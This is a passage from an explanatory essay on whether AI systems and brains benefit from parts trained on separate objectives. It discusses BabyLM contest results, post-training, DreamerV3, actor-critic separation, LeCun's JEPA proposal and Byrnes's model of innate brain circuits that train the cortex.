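Changing the mixture moved the best score by only one point. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-BERT was much larger, but the two differ in architecture and training settings as well as objectives. The organisers didn't train a GPT-BERT model on next-token prediction alone, so even a small amount of masked training might account for some of the gap. No mixture was best on every measure, and the model trained mostly on next-token prediction scored highest among these baselines on measures of how closely a model resembles people, such as whether the same words are difficult for both.

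Models with modified objectives also did well in the contest. In Strict-Small, a masked model whose training concentrated on the tokens it predicted least accurately won on language tasks, scoring 58.3 against 57.3 for the best baseline. In Strict, a diffusion model, which also learns by restoring masked text, won with 58.4, well below the best GPT-BERT result. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) lists similar systems among the strongest of recent years, including several that combine masked and next-token training.

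BabyLM's fourth contest is part of the EMNLP conference in 2026 and merges the image and interaction tracks into the two main ones. Entries on the public leaderboard suggest much the same conclusion. BLiMP, a common test, checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that the Strict-Small baseline scores in July were 65.2 for GPT-2 and 71.7 for a GPT-BERT trained mostly on next-token prediction. The paper's own model scored 71.2 with about a tenth of GPT-2's parameters, so models can improve a good deal without a new objective.

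An entry described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) added the next-internal-state loss and scored 72.3 on BLiMP, eighth of 127 entries. But the paper's two Strict-Small entries ranked only 53rd and 60th overall and differed from the GPT-2 baseline in more than their objectives.

Charpentier and colleagues conclude that changing the objective or the architecture has worked best, ahead of popular ideas such as presenting easy text first. This partly supports Marblestone's complaint that AI researchers have neglected loss functions. However, the strongest entries on language tasks changed the objective for the whole network, so they don't show whether giving different parts different objectives would help more.

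The contests also show which abilities need a lot of data. In a review of the first contest, Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from as much text as a person encounters, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble human learning. Some 2025 models scored about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at understanding what speakers imply, according to a study that Charpentier and colleagues single out for an award.

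Learning from examples in a prompt seems to need even more text. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The 2025 rules limited Strict models to a billion words, counting repeats, and the organisers found that these models couldn't learn reliably from prompts. A single objective may therefore be enough to produce this ability but require far more language than a child hears.

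Children also see and touch the things people talk about, so counting only words understates how much data they receive. The contests haven't shown that adding images closes the gap. The only new model in the 2025 image track scored 49.0 on language tasks, below both of the track's baselines and the text-only GPT-2 in the Strict track. The organisers think the image features they supplied may have held the models back.

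### Different objectives in sequence

Even a perfect next-token predictor would not always give the answer its users want, because it would also reproduce people's mistakes. If a tenth of the people who wrote "17 × 23 =" continued with 381 instead of the correct answer, 391, a perfect predictor would give 381 a probability of 0.1. Training a model on more text of the same kind would only bring its estimate closer to 0.1.

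Post-training deals with this by changing the objective. Developers usually begin by training the model to predict the tokens of good example answers. People or another model may then choose the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, the model writes a complete answer and a program tests it. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that passed. This last stage is reinforcement learning, which uses a score instead of a correct next token. These stages apply different objectives to largely the same parameters.

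Charpentier and colleagues published a small example in full. Their model wrote the second half of a passage, and a larger model corrected it. The small model then trained on the corrected text for seven passes with a next-token loss, followed by two passes with a preference loss that favoured the correction over its own version. They ran 20 such rounds. During the preference stage, they also added the next-token loss with a weight of 0.2, to limit how far the preference loss could move the model from what it had learned. The system therefore used the two objectives in sequence and also combined them by scalarisation.

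The model trained with interaction scored 54.1 on language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 model trained only on ordinary text. The organisers judged that learning from interaction was not yet as effective as plain pretraining in this setting. Post-training can change how a model uses its knowledge without making it acquire that knowledge more efficiently.

Under the 2016 hypothesis, the brain's cost functions change over development and differ between areas. Post-training resembles only the change over development. As far as developers have disclosed, today's leading models are trained on other objectives besides next-token prediction, but they don't have separate objectives for different regions.

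The rapid progress of these models is evidence that a system can become very capable without separate regional objectives. It doesn't show that the models learned efficiently, or that next-token prediction was enough, since they also went through post-training. Developers of closed models publish only part of how they train them, so outside researchers can't measure how much data each stage used or how much each objective contributed to the finished model.

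## AI systems whose parts are trained on different objectives

The fourth premise of the argument for AI is that engineers can specify separate objectives and combine them in one working system. The reinforcement learning system DreamerV3 is good evidence for this. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 150 tasks, from video games to simulated robots. The only setting they changed between tasks was how often the system reused old experience.

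### How DreamerV3 learns

Dreamer combines an actor and a critic with a third neural network, the world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the results of actions.

At each step, an encoder in the world model compresses what the agent sees into a short code. Another part keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions, and uses it to guess the next code before the encoder receives the next image. The world model also has to rebuild the image from the code and the memory, and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. Its loss has three terms:

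$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \, L_{\text{rep}}$$

The first term measures the errors in the rebuilt image, the reward and the continuation. The other two measure the gap between the guessed code and the encoder's code, with the stop-gradient on opposite sides. $L_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the guess towards the code, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ moves the code towards the guess with a tenth of the weight. If $L_{\text{rep}}$ had too much weight, the encoder might give every image the same code, which would be easy to predict but useless. Hafner and colleagues also switch off both of these terms when the gap is already small, so that training concentrates on the first term.

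The critic and the actor learn from imagined experience. Starting from a situation the agent has been in, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the resulting code and reward, and the process repeats for up to 16 steps. Suppose the critic values both the first situation and the next one at 0.5, and the world model predicts a reward of 0.2 for the action between them. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the estimated return $R$ is 0.2 + 0.997 × 0.5, or about 0.70. Dreamer blends several such estimates, calculated over different numbers of steps. In this one-step example, the critic's loss moves its value for the first situation from 0.5 towards 0.70.

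The actor's loss for the same action, without a term that encourages exploration, is

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\,\text{sg}\!\left[\frac{R - v}{\max(1, S)}\right] \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $v$ is the critic's value, $S$ is the typical spread of returns, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the actor gave the action. If $S$ is below 1, the bracket is about 0.2. It is positive because the action turned out better than the critic predicted, so training makes the action more likely.

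Without the stop-gradient, sg, gradient descent could also lower this loss by raising $v$, even if the higher value was inaccurate. Similarly, if training could change the world model's predictions to increase the actor's reward, the easiest change might be to predict rewards that don't exist. A system that learns from its own predictions therefore needs some parts trained for accuracy and another trained for reward. This reason for separate objectives would apply to a computer as much as to a brain, because it doesn't depend on how easily error signals can travel through the system.

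### Removing the prediction signal or the reward signal

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer in the video game Minecraft, rewarding it for each of 12 milestones that led up to finding a diamond. All ten agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time, without any human examples. The researchers made blocks break faster than in the normal game because an agent that starts by acting at random would almost never hold a button down long enough to break them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023 preprint) reports that agents still found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Their average score was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of three other methods.

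Dreamer also learned from less experience. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms, Hafner and colleagues report that it averaged 71.4% of human performance (capped at 100% per task) after 100 million steps. IMPALA, an earlier method, reached 66.3% after ten times as many steps, and PPO, a standard method, reached 35.9% after 100 million.

These scores can't show how much the separate objectives contributed. PPO also has an actor and a critic, and Dreamer differs from it in architecture, use of old experience and many details of training.

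An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time, is more informative. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues compared the full system with two altered versions. In one, errors about reward and value couldn't change the world model's codes, and in the other, errors in the rebuilt images couldn't change them. Performance depended mostly on learning from errors in the rebuilt images, though learning from reward and value errors improved it further on some of the tasks. The researchers report learning curves but no summary number for the difference.

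This result supports the view that reward alone is a poor training signal for perception, since the system has an image to reconstruct at every step in Minecraft but receives no reward at most of them. It is weaker support for keeping objectives separate. In the full system, errors about reward and value evidently reach the codes, since the researchers had to block them for the test. The codes therefore learn from a weighted combination of objectives, which worked best on some tasks. The ablation compared different training signals for one part of the system, whereas a test of separation would keep all the signals and vary which parts each one could change.

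### What an actor and a critic learn when separated

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to that test. It compares two versions of agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. In one version, the actor and critic shared most of a network, which learned from both losses. In the other, each had its own network and loss.

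An assembly line example shows why this might matter. An agent inspects parts one at a time and must accept good ones and reject defective ones. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor needs only information about whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts left, because each one is a chance to earn more reward. If the actor received only the features that are ideal for the critic, it couldn't tell good parts from defective ones, and the best it could do would be to reject everything.

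The researchers measured what the two networks had learned with mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half the parts are defective and a feature $X$ always shows whether the current part is one of them. The feature and the part's condition $Y$ each have an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is also 1 bit, because knowing one settles the other, so they share 1 bit of information. For PPO, separation changed the information in the features by these amounts, compared with the shared network:

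| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic came to represent how the game unfolds, while the actor kept the information relevant to its actions. The actor's features also became less tied to particular training levels. This should help it on new levels, because features that identify a level let an agent memorise what to do there.

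Two separate networks have more parameters than one shared network, so Garcin and colleagues also varied the size of both designs. The separated version still outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. If the shared network had been too small to hold both sets of features, making it larger should have helped more. A better explanation may be that the critic's loss trains the shared features to identify levels, which a larger network can do just as well.

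Sharing features isn't always harmful. Two other algorithms in the study regularly train the actor's features to predict value as well, using larger and more varied batches of experience, and they perform better for it. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, whatever the information is about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a dominant critic loss can leave shared features poor for choosing actions, while a dominant actor loss can make the critic inaccurate and training unstable.

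The separated actor's features in the table contained 37% more information about future reward, although nothing trained them to predict it. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the agent's experience. The actor's updates depend on the critic's estimates, which steer the agent towards situations that are informative about value. What the agent saw therefore contained more of this information, but the actor didn't get better at extracting it. This steering generally made performance worse. Two parts with separate parameters and losses can therefore still interfere with each other through the data they collect.

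### LeCun's proposal

LeCun (2022) proposed a more ambitious system in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. As Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains, it has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts future states from the actions that the agent is considering.
- The cost module measures the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed. The other, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
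- Short-term memory stores states of the world and their costs.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

Several of these modules have different objectives. The world model learns to predict the world, the critic learns to predict discomfort, and the actor tries to reduce it. The intrinsic cost, which VentureBeat compares to hunger, thirst, pain and fear in animals, doesn't learn. But according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), the cost module combines everything into a single number, so the actor, unlike the agent of Dulberg and colleagues, doesn't receive a separate value for each need.

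Perception and the world model do most of the learning. In a talk the same year, LeCun argued that they also have the most information to learn from. A reward provides a few bits now and then, a human label provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting parts of a video from other parts provides millions. This is a strong argument for learning by prediction, but many of the bits in a video describe details such as the exact movement of leaves, which few agents need to know.

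LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Instead of predicting the pixels of the next image, the system predicts a code for it. In a simple form, with an encoder $E$ and a predictor $P$, the loss for an image $x$ and a later image $y$ is

$$L = \lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

If the positions of the leaves are unpredictable, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving them out of the code. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, gives this as the reason for predicting in an abstract space. But the encoder could also leave out everything, because the loss is 0 if every image gets the same code. Dreamer avoids this because it has to rebuild the image. A JEPA doesn't, so it needs another safeguard. *MuDreamer* (2024) similarly changes Dreamer so that its world model learns without reconstruction.

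LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue world models at a new company, AMI Labs. He considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In December 2025, he and engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model of images and language. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. The gain in efficiency is useful, but the result tests prediction in a space of codes, not whether the six modules would work together.

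AMI had no product or research result of its own when it announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026, according to LeMagIT. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project "starts with fundamental research" (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In September, its vice-president of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was still in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026). LeCun's design is therefore a detailed proposal for combining objectives, with encouraging results for one of its ideas.

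### Language models with brain-like modules

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2026) splits the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts named after functions of the brain: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. It then post-trains the model with a curriculum designed to make the experts specialise. In an ordinary mixture of experts, nobody decides in advance what each expert should do.

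The 2025 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* used localizers, a method from neuroscience, to check whether the experts had taken on their intended roles. A localizer is a short test that finds the parts of a brain involved in a particular function. The language test consistently picked out units in the language expert, and a test for demanding reasoning mostly picked out the logic expert. A test for thinking about other people's minds didn't pick out the social expert. The researchers think this may be because its dataset was so small.

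AlKhamissi and colleagues report on their poster that the model matched or outperformed comparable models on reasoning benchmarks and in how closely its behaviour resembled people's. They also say that users can steer it while it is running. A modular model could be worthwhile even if its scores were no higher, because users could steer it and engineers could see which expert was handling a request.

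However, the experts seem to have been trained on different data but with the same objective. The paper describes a curriculum for producing specialisation, not a different loss for each expert. The model shows that engineers can assign functions to parts of a language model, which is easier than giving each part its own objective.

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a modular architecture in which language models take on different roles in planning. This is further from training parts on different objectives. Prompting can make one copy of a model suggest moves and another look for mistakes without changing either copy's parameters, so modules made this way have different functions but don't learn from them. If such a system plans better than a single model, the improvement could come from the division of roles, checking the work, or the extra computation.

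### Comparisons with a single objective

To find out whether separate objectives help, researchers need to compare them with a single objective in a system of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Few have done this. The comparison below includes the robot model of Driess and colleagues and the fruit-collecting agent of van Seijen and colleagues, both from earlier sections.

| System | Do parts have their own objectives? | Comparison with a single objective |
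|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes, with some mixing in the world model | No, the ablation removed training signals |
| Actor and critic in Garcin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with features that learned from both losses |
| Robot model with a blocked gradient | Yes | Yes, with an otherwise identical model |
| Fruit-collecting agent | Only in the output heads | Yes, with an identical network |
| LeCun's proposal | Yes, on paper | VL-JEPA tested only one idea from it |
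| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | Apparently not | Doesn't apply |

All three controlled comparisons involved agents or robots that had to choose actions, and all found an advantage for separate objectives on at least some tasks. In two of them, the separation protected one part from gradients that suited another part's job. Those gradients came from the critic in one case and from a new, untrained part in the other. The advantage may not carry over to a language model, whose parts may have no such conflict.

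Even the comparison by Garcin and colleagues changed two things at once, because the separated actor and critic each had their own features and their own loss. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could train two networks, each on both losses, then use one as the actor and the other as the critic. If this version did as well as the fully separated one, the advantage would come from the separate parameters. A similar test for the cognitive reasoners would keep the four experts and give each its own loss.

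### The costs of combining objectives

Each additional objective has to be balanced against the others, and they often come in very different sizes. A robot's sensor might give readings around 1 and another around 1,000. If the world model predicts 0 for both, the second squared error is a million times larger than the first, and training will mostly ignore the first sensor. Hafner and colleagues reduce this difference by predicting a compressed version of each reading:

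$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x) \, \ln(|x| + 1)$$

This turns 1 into about 0.69 and 1,000 into about 6.91, so the second squared error is only about 99 times larger. Dreamer needs several such techniques, including the one that divides the actor's signal by the spread of returns. In the ablations, each technique was critical on some tasks but made little difference on others. An engineer who tested a new system on only a few tasks could easily leave out a technique the system would need later.

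The parts also change while they are learning from one another. The critic estimates the reward the actor will earn, but the actor keeps improving, and the critic's targets depend partly on its own earlier estimates. To stabilise the critic, Hafner and colleagues keep a slowly changing average of its parameters and penalise it for moving too far from the predictions those averaged parameters produce. They also start the critic and the reward predictor with outputs of zero, because random early predictions could make the agent expect large rewards that don't exist and delay its learning.

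Errors can also pass from one part to another. The actor never learns directly from real rewards, so if the world model wrongly predicts a reward behind a door, the actor will learn to open it. When the agent opens the door and finds nothing, that experience is added to the world model's training data and can correct the mistake, but this only happens where the agent goes. Errors in the critic affect what the actor learns about the more distant future, because each imagined path ends after 16 steps and the actor depends on the critic for nearly everything beyond that. Rewards just past that point still matter, since at a discount factor of 0.997 a reward 16 steps away keeps about 95% of its value.

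Dreamer also needs more computation than PPO. In one typical setting, PPO ran about ten times faster, largely because Dreamer trains on the same experience many more times. The extra computation is worthwhile for a robot, whose experience is slow and expensive to collect, but not for a game that a computer can simulate with little computation.

### The bitter lesson

The most general objection to all these designs is Sutton's bitter lesson, which suggests that more computing power will eventually make hand-chosen modules and objectives unnecessary. World Labs, one of AMI's rivals, chose a simpler design for its world model *Atlas* (2026), a single transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The company claims that Atlas improves with more training computation and outperforms leading specialised models at reconstructing scenes in three dimensions.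 But Atlas generates and simulates scenes rather than pursuing goals, so it doesn't replace an actor or a critic.

The objection applies more to some designs than to others. Choosing four experts for a language model relies on a theory of how human thought divides up, and a larger model might find a better division by itself. Engineers also designed the fruit-collecting agent's rewards for one task. By contrast, predicting what comes next, estimating future reward and choosing actions are useful in almost any environment. Dreamer uses these same three objectives for Minecraft and simulated robots, so it is the kind of general method that Sutton recommends.

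Dreamer, whose parts have separate objectives, also improves with scale. Hafner and colleagues trained six versions with 12 million to 400 million parameters on two tasks, and the larger ones scored higher and needed less experience. This doesn't show that separating objectives becomes more valuable as systems grow. Garcin and colleagues found an advantage for separate networks in models with at most a few million parameters. That advantage might shrink or disappear at the size of today's leading language models, which are much larger than even the largest Dreamer.

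## The proposal that an innate part of the brain trains the rest

Engineers chose Dreamer's objectives and wrote them into the program. Nobody does this for a brain, so something in the brain itself has to supply the rewards and other training signals that its regions learn from. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes that a small, mostly innate part of the brain supplies these signals, and that the rest of the brain starts out largely untrained and learns from them.

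### Two subsystems

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, an essay first published in 2024, Byrnes calls the two parts the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala (which is important for fear). Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its parameters start out random, so its output is of little use to the animal at first. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds rules for particular situations, such as making digestive enzymes while eating. The genome specifies these rules, and experience changes them much less than it changes the learning subsystem.

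Some of the rules produce behaviour directly. For example, mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects straight to a circuit that makes the mouse run. Other rules produce training signals. As Marblestone explains in Asterisk, a reward for surviving or reproducing would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution built in intermediate rewards, such as those for food, warmth, play and exploration. The rewards can differ between species even when the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure, as with squirrels, which learn to bury nuts, and people, who learn to deceive one another.

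The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing to train the rest of the brain, because it has to respond correctly before the cortex has learned anything. For vision, it has the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that quickly detects motion, faces and threats using mostly innate rules.

Under the 2016 hypothesis, different areas of the cortex have different cost functions. In Byrnes's model, the cortex learns about the world by predicting sensory input, and much of the variety in training signals is in the striatum and amygdala. His model could therefore be right even if every area of the cortex shares one predictive objective.

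### Concepts that the genome can't point to

Marblestone illustrates the main problem with a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague whose work he admires. Part of the shame is a negative signal from the steering subsystem, but the concepts of "scientist" and "admiration" exist only in the learning subsystem, and only after years of experience. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent "admired colleague", so it can't contain an instruction to connect them to a circuit for shame.

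The preprint version of Byrnes's essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), describes a person's understanding of the world as a large unlabelled data structure. Some states of this structure, such as the one that represents an insult, somehow have to trigger the right innate reaction. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for how symbols become connected to what they stand for.

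Innate wiring between regions can't solve the problem by itself. Evolution could make one area of the cortex specialise in sounds and another in faces, but that wouldn't distinguish between facts that come through the same senses and involve the same kinds of concepts. Byrnes gives the example of hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute. Hearing that Fang thinks you're cute might produce a very different reaction.

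### How a thought assessor learns

Byrnes's solution starts with a brainstem circuit that the genome can specify. The circuit responds to simple patterns of shape and movement that resemble a scurrying spider. It may mistakenly respond to a centipede and miss a venomous spider that is sitting still. When it fires, it triggers physiological arousal, including a faster heartbeat.

A second circuit, in the learning subsystem, learns to predict this reaction a fraction of a second in advance from whatever the person is thinking. Byrnes calls such a circuit a thought assessor. It learns by supervised learning, but the brain supplies the correct answers itself:

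| Supervised learning | Byrnes's term | In the spider example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Context | Current activity in the cortex, including thoughts about spiders |
| Prediction | Output | How much arousal is about to occur |
| Target | Supervisor | How much arousal the steering subsystem produces |
| Error | – | Target minus prediction |

A minimal assessor could add up weighted inputs and adjust the weights in proportion to the error:

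$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta \, (y - \hat{y}) \, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if pattern $i$ is active in the cortex and 0 if it isn't, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $y$ is the target. This is gradient descent on half the squared error.

Suppose all the weights start at 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.2. A child sees a spider in the basement, and the innate detector fires, so the target and the error are both 1. The weights for "spider" and "basement" each rise to 0.2. On the next visit to the basement there is no spider. The prediction is 0.2 and the target is 0, so the weight for "basement" falls to 0.16. Then the child sees a spider in the garden. The prediction is 0.2 and the error is 0.8, which raises the weight for "spider" to 0.36. Over many such experiences, "spider" becomes a strong predictor of arousal, while the places where spiders appeared become weak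 ones.

Now somebody tells the child that there is a spider behind her. The innate detector doesn't respond because she can't see the spider, but the word activates the pattern for "spider" in her cortex, and the assessor predicts arousal. This can happen even if she has never heard the word while looking at a real spider. She could have learned from a picture book that the word and the animal go together, because the cortex learns such connections by prediction, without help from the assessor. The assessor generalises this well because its inputs are concepts that apply to many situations.

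The assessor could also learn the wrong thing. If the child is daydreaming about a concert when the spider appears, her cortex is representing the concert, and the assessor might connect arousal with concerts. Byrnes thinks an innate reflex prevents most of this by turning her attention, as well as her eyes, towards the spider.

### When the prediction becomes its own target

The minimal version has a flaw. Suppose the weight for "spider" has reached 0.9, and the child's brother shouts "spider!" as a joke. The prediction is 0.9, but the innate detector doesn't fire, so the target is 0 and the weight falls to 0.72. After four such jokes, it would be about 0.37.

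In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, a post in his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes proposes that the prediction can trigger the reaction by itself. The steering subsystem normally goes along with the assessor's output, which he calls defer-to-predictor mode. When innate circuits have evidence of their own, they impose a different value, which he calls override mode. In simplified form, the target at time $t$ is

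$$y_t = \begin{cases} g_t & \text{in override mode} \\ \hat{y}_{t+1} & \text{in defer-to-predictor mode} \end{cases}$$

where $g_t$ is the value that the innate circuits impose and $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ is the assessor's own next prediction. As long as the child's thoughts stay the same, the next prediction equals the current one, so the error is 0 and the fear doesn't fade. If her thoughts change, perhaps because she turns round and sees an empty floor, the newer prediction becomes the target for the older one.

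Overrides can also end a reaction that has gone on too long. Byrnes's example comes from a book by David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a high-school student. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about 15 minutes of terror, it suddenly vanished and didn't come back. In Byrnes's interpretation, the assessors kept predicting danger until an innate circuit reset Burns's heart rate and stress hormones, which created the first large error for the assessors to learn from. Under the minimal version, the fear would instead have declined gradually, since every uneventful second would lower the weights. Byrnes admits that his interpretation "kinda feels like speculation piled on top of speculation", though he thinks it is right.

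Using the next prediction as a target is the main idea of temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating future reward. The usual version adds each new reward to the next prediction, so the system learns to predict the sum of future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to a version in which the new signal replaces the prediction, so the system learns to predict the next override. He points out that when he stubs his toe, 40 seconds of pain doesn't seem twice as bad as 20, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which it was. He doesn't think the choice between versions matters much for the overall model.

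### Many assessors and one estimate of value

Byrnes proposes that the brain has many of these circuits working in parallel. One might predict pain in the arm, and others might predict goosebumps, eating, or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One of them predicts valence, roughly how good or bad a thought is for the animal overall, and plays the role of the critic in reinforcement learning. Marblestone says there may be hundreds to thousands of these assessors. Their targets are innate, but they learn what triggers them. For example, the thought of debt can come to activate several assessors, even though there is no innate assessor for debt.

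Byrnes describes how the valence assessor could keep a person working toward a delayed reward. Someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of putting on a cosy sweater that is upstairs. The walk takes 30 seconds, and no innate circuit detects anything pleasant until the sweater is on, but the person thinks about the sweater the whole way. After a few such trips, the assessor has learned to associate the thought of the sweater with the pleasure of wearing it, which gives the person a reason to keep climbing.

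A learner with a single reward would have only this assessor. The others add information that a single number can't represent. Suppose a person thinks of walking to a bakery in the rain, and separate assessors predict eating at 0.8 and feeling cold at 0.6. If the person has just had lunch, innate circuits could immediately give less weight to the predicted eating. A learner that stored only the walk's overall value would need new experience to revise it, unless it had already learned how hunger affects that value. Dulberg and colleagues found a similar advantage in agents with a separate learner for each need, although in Byrnes's model much of the arbitration evolved.

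Separate targets should also make learning faster, since supervised learning is generally more efficient than reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects evolution to have used supervised learning wherever the correct answer becomes available afterwards. The brain still needs reinforcement learning for cases where it doesn't, such as when a mathematician's proof fails and there is no signal about what the next step should have been.

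The assessors' objectives are less separate, in the sense that matters for learning, than their number suggests. If their targets were fixed, adding their errors into one loss would train them the same way, because no assessor uses another's parameters. The more important separation is between the assessors and the cortex. Changes in the cortex alter an assessor's input and therefore what it should learn. But the cortex learns its concepts by prediction, so an assessor's errors don't directly change those concepts, much as in a network with a gradient block. By the test for a single objective described earlier, no single loss could produce both kinds of learning.

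### From spiders to social motives

Explaining shame or affection takes more than a spider detector, because these feelings depend on other people. In Byrnes's essay, the process has four steps:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of people, and switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species.
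2. An assessor has already learned, from the person's own experiences, which patterns in the cortex go with feeling pleasure.
3. The flag briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily sensations. The patterns for feelings in the cortex then reflect how the other person seems to feel.
4. The assessor responds to these patterns as usual, but since the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats its output as a sign of the other person's pleasure.

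The steering subsystem can then produce a reward when a friend seems pleased, which would be a basis for compassion. It would reverse the sign of that reward when an enemy seems pleased, which would be a basis for spite.

Byrnes argues that the same circuit would also make people want to be liked. It is most active when somebody makes eye contact or starts talking, which is usually when that person is thinking about you. Wanting a friend to feel pleasure therefore largely becomes wanting the friend to feel pleased with you. This would partly explain the scientist's embarrassment. If his colleague looks at him with displeasure, the circuit produces a negative signal, and the steering subsystem doesn't need to represent what a scientist is.

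Byrnes says the innate detectors, the predictors and the division into two subsystems are "rock-solid" in his mind. He is less sure about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and he calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### Evidence from cells, flies and songbirds

Marblestone reviews the biological evidence in Asterisk. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in Nature in 2023 that, in mice, the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types. This fits Byrnes's division, since a part full of special-purpose rules should need many cell types, while a general learner could repeat a few types many times. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and reflexes, which would require specialised cells in almost any theory. A count of cell types doesn't show how many of them produce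 training signals. It also doesn't show that the cortex starts out untrained, because evolution could have specified detailed connections between a few cell types.

Fruit flies provide more direct evidence of multiple teaching signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to combinations of features of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, to external events. Each kind signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. Something like a bank of assessors could therefore have evolved very long ago.

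Researchers don't yet know what each compartment learns to predict. The fly's 20 signals might all serve a single prediction of reward, as in Lee and colleagues' model of dopamine. Byrnes's model would gain support if a compartment turned out to predict a particular reaction, such as freezing, regardless of whether the outcome was good or bad for the fly.

Songbirds show that a brain can generate rewards by comparing its own behaviour with something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. These error signals are strong when the bird sings alone. When it sings to a mate, its brain suppresses them and the bird performs the song as it has learned it.

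Marblestone interprets this to mean that the bird builds something like a thought assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's, then uses it to train its singing. The findings are strong evidence that rewards can depend on learned content and on social context, but weaker evidence for the assessor mechanism. The spider assessor gets its targets from an innate detector, but no innate detector could recognise a match with a song the bird hasn't heard yet. The bird might have an innate circuit that compares sounds with a memory, in which case it wouldn't need to learn the comparison from an innate reaction.

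Marblestone also cites studies of social drives in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after it ends. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another circuit that combines an internal drive with social contact to control mating. These studies support the claim that the steering subsystem contains social motives. They don't test whether those motives become attached to learned concepts, because a mouse could seek company using innate cues such as smell and touch.

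### Objections and replies

Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and several years. Some of the proposed parts have no known location in the brain. Byrnes guesses, without firm evidence, that the flag for thinking about other people is in the hypothalamus. To look for it, he suggests finding an innate detector for faces or voices, tracing where its output goes, and studying those places one at a time. He expects the assessors for social instincts to be mostly small clusters of cells in the amygdala, the lateral septum (a small structure near the middle of the brain) and part of the nucleus accumbens. Recordings that average over a large region of the striatum could miss them.

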